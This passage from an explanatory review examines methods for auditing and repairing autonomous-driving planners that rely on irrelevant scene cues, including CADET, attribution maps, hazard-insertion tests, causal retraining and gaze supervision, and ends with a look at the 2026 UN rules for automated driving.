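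They therefore added a new irrelevant object to each scene, ran the audit and the masking with and without it, and compared the plans. This test does not reward the mask for deleting objects that were already in the scene.

| Objects removed | Stability when an irrelevant object is added | Share of objects removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.822 | 0% |
| Those CADET flags | 0.969 | 13% |
| All with low plausibility | 0.993 | 67% |

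The planner that loses two thirds of its objects is the most stable, so stability alone is a poor target. CADET's mask changed the plan most in a scene where the artificial planner had slowed for three objects beside the road and covered 23.0 metres. After masking, it covered 35.9 metres along a clear lane.

CADET flagged 80 per cent of the added objects. It missed the others mostly because their influence fell below the threshold, not because it scored their plausibility wrongly. CADET divides every influence by the largest in the frame, so an object can fall below the threshold when a more influential one is present.

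### The audit of SparseDrive

Guo and colleagues then applied CADET to SparseDrive, a real planner with six cameras, on 81 frames from nuScenes. A nuScenes scene has about 40 labelled frames, so the test set amounts to only two short drives. They reset the planner's memory before each frame, which keeps the frames independent but differs from normal driving.

The audit is fast because it reruns only the planning stage. It took minutes on one graphics card, whereas the coarse-to-fine attribution search would take more than a day for 81 frames of UniAD.

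| Objects | Average relative change in the plan when one is removed |
|---|---|
| Relevant (plausibility of at least 0.6) | 0.046 |
| Irrelevant (plausibility below 0.2) | 0.005 |
| Most influential irrelevant object in each frame | 0.048 |

A change of 0.048 is large enough to matter. If a car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its plan shortens by 4.8 per cent throughout, the last waypoint, 30 metres ahead, moves 1.4 metres closer to the car.

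The 9.5-fold gap between the first two rows is good evidence that SparseDrive mostly distinguishes between relevant and irrelevant objects. The third row seems to show serious exceptions, but the comparison is uneven because it sets the strongest of many irrelevant objects against an average relevant one.

The frames contained about 39 irrelevant objects each. If the influences followed an exponential distribution, which is common when most values are small and a few are large, the largest in each frame would average about 0.021. The measured value is more than twice that, so some frames probably contain an irrelevant object with unusually high influence, unless the values are naturally more uneven than an exponential distribution.

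A second comparison has a similar problem. The 150 objects that CADET flagged had an average influence of 0.056, compared with 0.041 for 64 relevant objects. Guo and colleagues call this a direct sign of causal confusion inside the planner. But without the environment factor, CADET flags only objects whose influence is more than half the largest in their frame, while the relevant objects include some with weak influence. A fairer comparison would apply the same influence threshold to both groups.

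Dividing by the largest influence also makes flags hard to avoid on a quiet road. With 64 relevant objects in 81 frames, at least 17 frames had no relevant object. The most influential object in such a frame still has I = 1, so CADET flags it whenever its plausibility is below 0.5, even if removing it moves the plan by only a centimetre. Testers could avoid these false alarms by also requiring a minimum shift in metres.

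The plausibility estimate made the audit more selective. CADET flagged 1.63 objects per frame, compared with 2.26 for a rule based on influence alone. Guo and colleagues then removed the flagged objects and reran the planner.

| Objects removed | Displacement error | Collision rate | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 m | 0.00% | 0.887 |
| Those with high influence | 0.99 m | 0.16% | 0.881 |
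| Those CADET flags | 0.96 m | 0.08% | 0.896 |

Stability rose only slightly, from 0.887 to 0.896. This gain was also calculated with the flawed measure that removes objects with low plausibility, because real frames lack the labels that the better tests need. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the figure is an upper bound on the true effect.

Before masking, removing all the irrelevant objects moved SparseDrive's plan by 0.113 on the paper's scale (1 − 0.887). After masking, removing the remaining irrelevant objects still moved it by 0.104, so most of the effect came from objects that CADET had not flagged.

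These numbers suggest that much of the problem is spread thinly over many objects, although Guo and colleagues describe it as "concentrated rather than pervasive". The planner may also be reacting to an unusually empty list, which it rarely received in training. Either way, a method that tests one object at a time would miss this effect. Guo and colleagues leave a test for groups of objects to future work.

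### Relevant evidence that geometry misses

After the masking, SparseDrive's displacement error rose by 8 per cent. Guo and colleagues take this small change as proof that displacement error cannot detect spurious reliance. But the error could also have risen because some of the flagged objects were useful to the planner, and 81 frames are too few to tell.

An object can be useful evidence even if it cannot collide with the planner's car. Suppose a car in the next lane brakes for a pedestrian crossing behind it, out of view. The braking car is outside the corridor and not on a collision course, so its plausibility is close to zero. A good planner still slows down in response, because a driver who brakes for no visible reason may have seen something. CADET would flag the braking car, and masking it would remove the only warning of the pedestrian.

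Parked cars can also mark the edge of a road with no painted line, and a queue in the next lane can indicate a red signal that a lorry is hiding. In both cases, the planner relies on an object for what it reveals about the rest of the scene. When CADET raises a flag, the tester therefore still has to look at the frame and decide whether the object was informative.

The audit also covers only objects on the planner's list. If the detector misses a cyclist, CADET has nothing to remove and cannot measure how much the cyclist affects the plan. Scenery is not on the list either. The object classes normally used for detection on nuScenes include cars, pedestrians and traffic cones, but not mailboxes or buildings, so the audit of SparseDrive could not have found the mailbox shortcut that the artificial test was designed around.

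Guo and colleagues expect CADET to carry over to UniAD and VAD once the software is set up. Removing an object from the list may not be enough for UniAD, at least, because its planner also uses the bird's-eye map directly, and the object's features stay in that map. The plan might then barely change, and CADET would report little influence for an object that the planner still depends on.

Testers could avoid relying on the object list by combining CADET's plausibility estimate with attribution on the images. They would measure each image region's influence by hiding it, and give the region the plausibility of the object it shows. Guo and colleagues did not try this. The combined method would catch a planner that depends on a parked car its detector has missed, as long as another detector finds the car. A region showing a shop front or a row of trees would still have no plausibility value,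 so a tester would have to set one by hand.

People can identify some relevant objects that geometric criteria miss. The labels in *FocusDrive* include signals and other traffic controls, which matter because of traffic rules. But they mark only one object per scene, so an unmarked object may still be relevant. An auditor would need labels for everything that could reasonably affect the plan.

Recording where drivers look covers many more frames than marking objects by hand, and a model can predict gaze for new scenes. The gaze maps predicted by Liu and colleagues' model had a correlation of 0.64 with the recorded maps in ordinary driving, but 0.52 in footage of accidents, where an auditor would most want to know what mattered. Drivers also look at things that do not affect their driving, and they sometimes crash because they did not look at a hazard.

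## Using the signals before a planner is released

Before releasing a planner, a developer could use attribution to find suspicious scenes, then edit those scenes and run them in a simulator to learn whether the planner's reliance is dangerous. The table outlines one such audit, which combines methods from separate papers. It is not an established practice, and none of those papers tested the whole sequence.

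| Step | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Sample recorded frames | How common a problem is in the recorded conditions | Anything about streets or weather outside the recordings |
| Compute attribution maps | Which image regions a plan seems to depend on | Whether the plan should depend on them |
| Rank the frames by the attribution statistics | Which frames to inspect first | That the other frames are safe |
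| Add or remove the suspected cue | That the cue changes the plan | That the car would crash |
| Run the edited scene in closed loop | Whether the new plan leads to a crash or a needless stop in simulation | How often this would happen on real roads |
| Repair or restrict the planner, then repeat the audit | Whether the known fault is gone | That no other fault remains |

The sample should cover as many scenes as possible, because neighbouring frames in a scene are nearly identical. Taking three frames from each of the 150 nuScenes validation scenes would give 450 frames. If a fault affects 1 per cent of scenes, 150 randomly chosen scenes have a 78 per cent chance of including at least one affected scene.

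The ranking finds only some of the bad plans. When Yang and colleagues flagged the 5 per cent of held-out frames with the highest predicted displacement error, 34 to 44 per cent of the flagged frames were among the worst tenth. In a sample of 450 frames, a tester would flag about 22 and catch seven to ten of the 45 bad ones. The tester should therefore also inspect a random sample of unflagged frames to estimate how many bad plans the ranking misses. Yang and colleagues warn against treating the statistics as a safety certificate.

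If a recording includes the human driver's path and the positions of obstacles, a tester can calculate displacement error and collisions without attribution maps. Ranking frames by predicted error is therefore mainly useful for unlabelled recordings. On labelled recordings, attribution maps could still reveal correct plans that depend on irrelevant parts of the input, such as a stop at a crossing that the planner made because of a mailbox.

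If the maps highlight mailboxes in several frames, the tester can add and remove mailboxes, and make edits of the same size elsewhere as a control. If only the mailbox edits change the plan, a simulator can show whether the car actually stops or recovers when the next image arrives. Even if the planner passes 300 independent runs, its true failure rate in such scenes could be about 1 per cent.

### What the attribution maps cost

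The table estimates the computing time from Yang and colleagues' published times for their coarse-to-fine search, with frames processed one after another.

| Planner | One frame | 450 frames | All 6,019 validation frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 1,270 seconds | 6.6 days | 88 days |
| BridgeAD | 268 seconds | 1.4 days | 19 days |
| GenAD | 174 seconds | 22 hours | 12 days |

With 64 processors, UniAD's 88 days would shrink to about 33 hours, which is short enough for an offline audit. Repeating the maps with a second fill-in or after retraining doubles the computation.

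The search is too slow for live monitoring. It takes about 21 minutes to produce one map for UniAD, and a car at 10 metres per second would travel 12.7 kilometres in that time.

Testing a specific suspicion takes much less time. Tang and colleagues list UniAD's speed as 1.8 frames per second on one graphics card, so planning from an original image and an edited one takes about a second, plus the time needed to make the edit. A tester who already suspects that the planner over-relies on mailboxes can skip the maps and spend the time on edited scenes.

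### A large test with inserted hazards

In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited real nuScenes images on a large scale to add hazards, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle. They then compared each planner's paths before and after the edits.

A vision-language model judged which of 21 kinds of hazard would fit into each of 850 scenes, and found 3,446 of the 17,850 combinations suitable. An image editor then inserted the hazard into the relevant camera views, and a vision-language model reviewed the results, leaving 3,181 pairs of original and edited images. People inspected 168 of these and accepted 163. The planner received the same navigation command and history for both versions of a scene.

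The human driver's path may run straight through an inserted hazard, so displacement error no longer works as a score. Luo and colleagues instead marked a hazard region on the ground and calculated the area the car would sweep along its planned path. They used four measures:

- Unsafe rate is the share of plans that enter the hazard region.
- Clearance compliance is 0 for a plan that enters the region. Otherwise it is min(d/d_safe, 1), where d is the smallest distance to the region and d_safe is the required distance.
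- Proximity response is also 0 for a plan that enters the region. Otherwise it is d_safe/(|d − d_safe| + d_safe), which is highest when the car keeps exactly the required distance.
- Trajectory shift is the average distance between the plans for the original and edited images.

If the required distance is 1 metre, a plan that passes at half a metre scores 0.5 for compliance and 0.67 for proximity response. A plan that passes at 2 metres scores 1 for compliance and 0.5 for proximity response. Compliance is therefore the better guide to safety, while proximity response shows whether the planner swerved or stopped earlier than it needed to.

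The fourth column in the table is calculated from the second and third. It shows how much of the required distance the plans kept, on average, when they stayed out of the region.

| Planner | Unsafe rate | Clearance compliance | Share of required distance kept | Trajectory shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-P3 | 78.1% | 21.0% | 96% | 1.57 m |
| Impromptu VLA | 78.9% | 19.6% | 93% | 2.20 m |
| LightEMMA | 79.5% | 18.7% | 91% | 1.68 m |
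| VAD | 80.3% | 13.9% | 70% | 1.68 m |
| AutoVLA | 81.9% | 10.4% | 57% | 1.97 m |
| OmniDrive | 83.4% | 9.5% | 57% | 1.40 m |
| DrivoR | 92.1% | 4.9% | 62% | 1.25 m |

All seven planners did badly, but their ranking is hard to interpret. ST-P3 ranked first, even though it had by far the largest displacement error on clear nuScenes images in Fang and colleagues' tests. Some of its plans may have avoided the hazard by chance. A tester could check this by scoring each planner's original path against the same hazard region, but the main results do not include that comparison.

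Some hazards may also have been impossible to avoid. For example, a car that needs 12.5 metres to stop cannot stop in time for a pedestrian who appears 8 metres ahead. The test is also open-loop, so it does not show whether a planner would have reacted to the next image.

The plans shifted by more than a metre on average, mostly along the road instead of sideways. That could mean the planners detected many hazards but responded too weakly. Editing artefacts or random variation between runs could also explain part of the shift.

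*ExceptionDrive* can reveal that a planner relies too little on relevant evidence. It would not expose a planner that relies on something irrelevant, such as a mailbox, because every object or road defect it inserts should affect the trajectory. A tester could use the same editing method to add harmless objects, which should barely change the trajectory.

### Retraining with a causal adjustment

Once an audit has confirmed a fault, the developer can try to remove it through training. Tang and colleagues' CausalVAD is a version of the planner VAD designed to remove the influence of context, such as the link between intersections and braking.

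They ran a trained VAD over the training set and grouped its features into 10 clusters for objects, 3 for map elements and 6 for moving road users, using the clusters as proxies for driving contexts. They then trained a new planner from scratch with two kinds of module added. One corrects the classification of objects and map elements for what the context alone would suggest. The other estimates the part of each feature that the context could predict and subtracts some of it before the feature reaches the forecasting and planning stages.

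The table compares CausalVAD with VAD-tiny, the smaller version of VAD that it builds on.

| Test | VAD-tiny | CausalVAD |
|---|---|---|
| nuScenes displacement error | 0.74 m | 0.54 m |
| nuScenes collision rate | 0.44% | 0.11% |
| nuScenes displacement error in turns | 1.07 m | 0.69 m |
| Displacement error with reported speed set to zero | 6.94 m | 4.80 m |
| Collision rate with reported speed set to zero | 4.02% | 1.20% |
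| NAVSIM score | 80.5 | 87.2 |
| Bench2Drive driving score | 42.73 | 49.83 |
| Bench2Drive success rate | 14.18% | 19.42% |

CausalVAD improved on every test, including the closed-loop one, but it still failed about four in five Bench2Drive routes. The evidence that it depends less on shortcuts is weaker. Setting the reported speed to zero multiplied the displacement error by about nine for both CausalVAD and VAD-tiny. The two differed clearly only when the reported speed was set to an unrealistic 100 metres per second, which multiplied VAD-tiny's error by 25 and CausalVAD's by 11.

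These tests also did not add a misleading object to the images or hide a relevant one. A developer who used this method to remove a mailbox shortcut would have to repeat the edited-scene test on the new planner.

### Training on human gaze

Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, used eye tracking to teach a model which parts of an image matter. They recorded where experts looked while driving in CARLA or playing Atari games, and turned the gaze points into a mask that is brightest where the expert looked. The training loss is

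L = L_imitation + λ · L_gaze

where L_gaze is the difference between the mask and a map of how strongly the image network responds at each position, and λ sets its weight. The model needs gaze data only during training.

The driving test used ten Bench2Drive tasks that seemed especially likely to cause causal confusion, with 20 recorded drives for each. Compared with ordinary imitation learning, gaze training improved the driving score by 8.2 per cent on familiar routes and 8.5 per cent on new ones. These results come from only one trained model per method, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

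The Atari results are better evidence that the method reduces shortcuts. Banayeeanzade and colleagues trained eight models for each of 15 games, with and without a misleading symbol on the screen that showed the expert's previous action. Gaze training raised scores by an average of 13.0 per cent without the symbol and 27.1 per cent with it.

The extra loss affects how strongly the image network responds to each region, but later layers could still use a weak response to a mailbox. The researchers also note that the method is not designed to stop a policy from copying its previous actions.

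### Hiding inputs at random

Another remedy is to hide parts of the input during training so that the planner has to learn backup cues. In the earlier invented example, after ordinary training, the brake lights accounted for 90 per cent of the braking and the shrinking gap for 10 per cent.

Suppose the developer now hides each cue in a random 20 per cent of training frames, independently, while the correct braking stays the same. If a is the braking that the lights produce and b is the braking that the gap produces, training minimises

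0.64(1 − a − b)² + 0.16(1 − a)² + 0.16(1 − b)²

plus a constant for the frames in which both cues are hidden. The minimum is at a = b = 1/1.8, or about 0.56. If the bulbs fail, the planner now brakes at 56 per cent of the right strength instead of 10 per cent. With both cues visible, it brakes 11 per cent too hard, because this simple planner can only add the cues together. A neural network could learn to use either one without adding them.

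A method called OREO hides whole objects, because hiding random pixels would leave most of a brake light visible. It groups image regions that have similar learned codes and masks each group at random. In Banayeeanzade and colleagues' Atari tests, OREO raised scores by an average of 13.0 per cent in the normal games and 11.3 per cent in those with the misleading symbol, though it lowered scores in four of the 15 games with the symbol. Combining OREO with gaze training raised the average gains to 21.9 and 29.3 per cent, respectively.

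The driving test did not include OREO because OREO trained too slowly, so the results do not measure how much it would help a planner. Randomly hiding parts of the image could also teach a planner to ignore evidence that has no substitute. If the only red signal in a scene is hidden and the expert still stops, the planner has to learn to predict the stop from something else in the image, perhaps a mailbox.

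### Handing the decision to a conventional planner

A developer can also keep a model's perception and replace the part that chooses the path. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (Look, 2026) did this with UniAD, using 16 conventional planners that follow hand-written rules and read UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road layout.

Look tested them on 436 scenarios in HUGSIM, which inserts extra cars into reconstructions of real drives. The best replacement searches for a drivable path around stationary obstacles and then optimises the car's movement, checking it against the forecast positions of other cars. It raised the overall driving score from 32.0 to 41.8. The table gives the average score for each kind of inserted car.

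| Inserted car | UniAD's planner | Best conventional planner |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | 26.6 | 45.4 |
| Oncoming | 12.5 | 30.3 |
| Crossing | 22.0 | 37.1 |
| Driving in the same direction | 44.0 | 54.9 |
| Steering at the planner's car | 13.9 | 12.9 |
| None | 59.3 | 67.4 |

Seven of the 16 replacements scored lower than UniAD's planner, so hand-written rules do not guarantee better driving. HUGSIM does not penalise driving in the oncoming lane, so its scores may be too high for a planner that swerves around a stopped car.

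Swapping the planner also helps locate faults. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs, and in 31 of them the best replacement planner completed the route with the same perception system. Look attributes those 31 crashes to UniAD's planner. In another 131 runs, both planners hit a car, and the cause could be perception, planning or both.

A conventional planner would brake for a mailbox only if the perception system reported an obstacle in the car's way. But it can't use backup evidence that the perception system doesn't report. For example, it would have received information about the two cars that UniAD's tracking module missed only if they appeared in UniAD's separate forecast of occupied space.

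If no repair works, the developer can restrict the conditions the planner drives in, for example by excluding fog. The car must then recognise fog reliably, and this kind of check failed in the Tesla crashes NHTSA reviewed. CADET proposes deleting suspicious objects from the planner's list while the car is moving, which is riskier because it could remove a real obstacle.

### What safety rules ask for

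UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving in June 2026. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* says identical rules will be part of two treaties. Countries in the 1958 agreement recognise each other's vehicle approvals, but the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no mutual recognition.

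The version for the 1958 agreement, UN Regulation No. 185, was still a draft in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) formally notified governments of it on 30 July, and it will take effect six months after that unless more than a fifth of the parties (at least 13 of the 62) object. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026), in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, identify the other version as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and expect Canada to update its standards in the coming years.

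WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the rules' main requirements. An automated system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and its manufacturer must show that the system poses no unreasonable risk. Manufacturers also need audited safety management, credible test methods, monitoring after release and a device that records safety data.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds that manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and document a safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

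None of these summaries lists a requirement for evidence about what a planner relies on. The draft rules do include a statement on the use of artificial intelligence, which is discussed in *ADS* (2025), a paper from the industry associations CLEPA and OICA. A separate guidance document explains how to apply the rules, but according to GlobalAutoRegs it adds no new obligations, so it could recommend a reliance audit but not require one.

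A manufacturer could still include an audit in its safety case. For example, it could support the claim that a car brakes for slowing traffic by showing that the planner still brakes when the lead car's lights are hidden and the shrinking gap is visible. It would also need to show that the edited images are realistic enough for the result to be valid.

ISO 26262, one of several relevant industry standards, covers hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software. Atakishiyev and colleagues describe four problems that machine learning creates for automotive safety: training can give different results each time, the data may omit dangerous situations, measured error rates may be unreliable, and people cannot easily interpret the model.

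ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, so it is a closer fit for a planner that brakes for mailboxes because it learned to. ISO/PAS 8800 covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and UL 4600 covers safety cases for autonomous products. Results from a reliance audit could serve as evidence under any of the three.

The UN rules do not apply to driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's Full Self-Driving. For vehicles they cover, the recorded safety data could help investigators test after a crash whether the planner relied too heavily on a narrow region of its input, but only if the records include the camera images and investigators can run the software version the vehicle was using.
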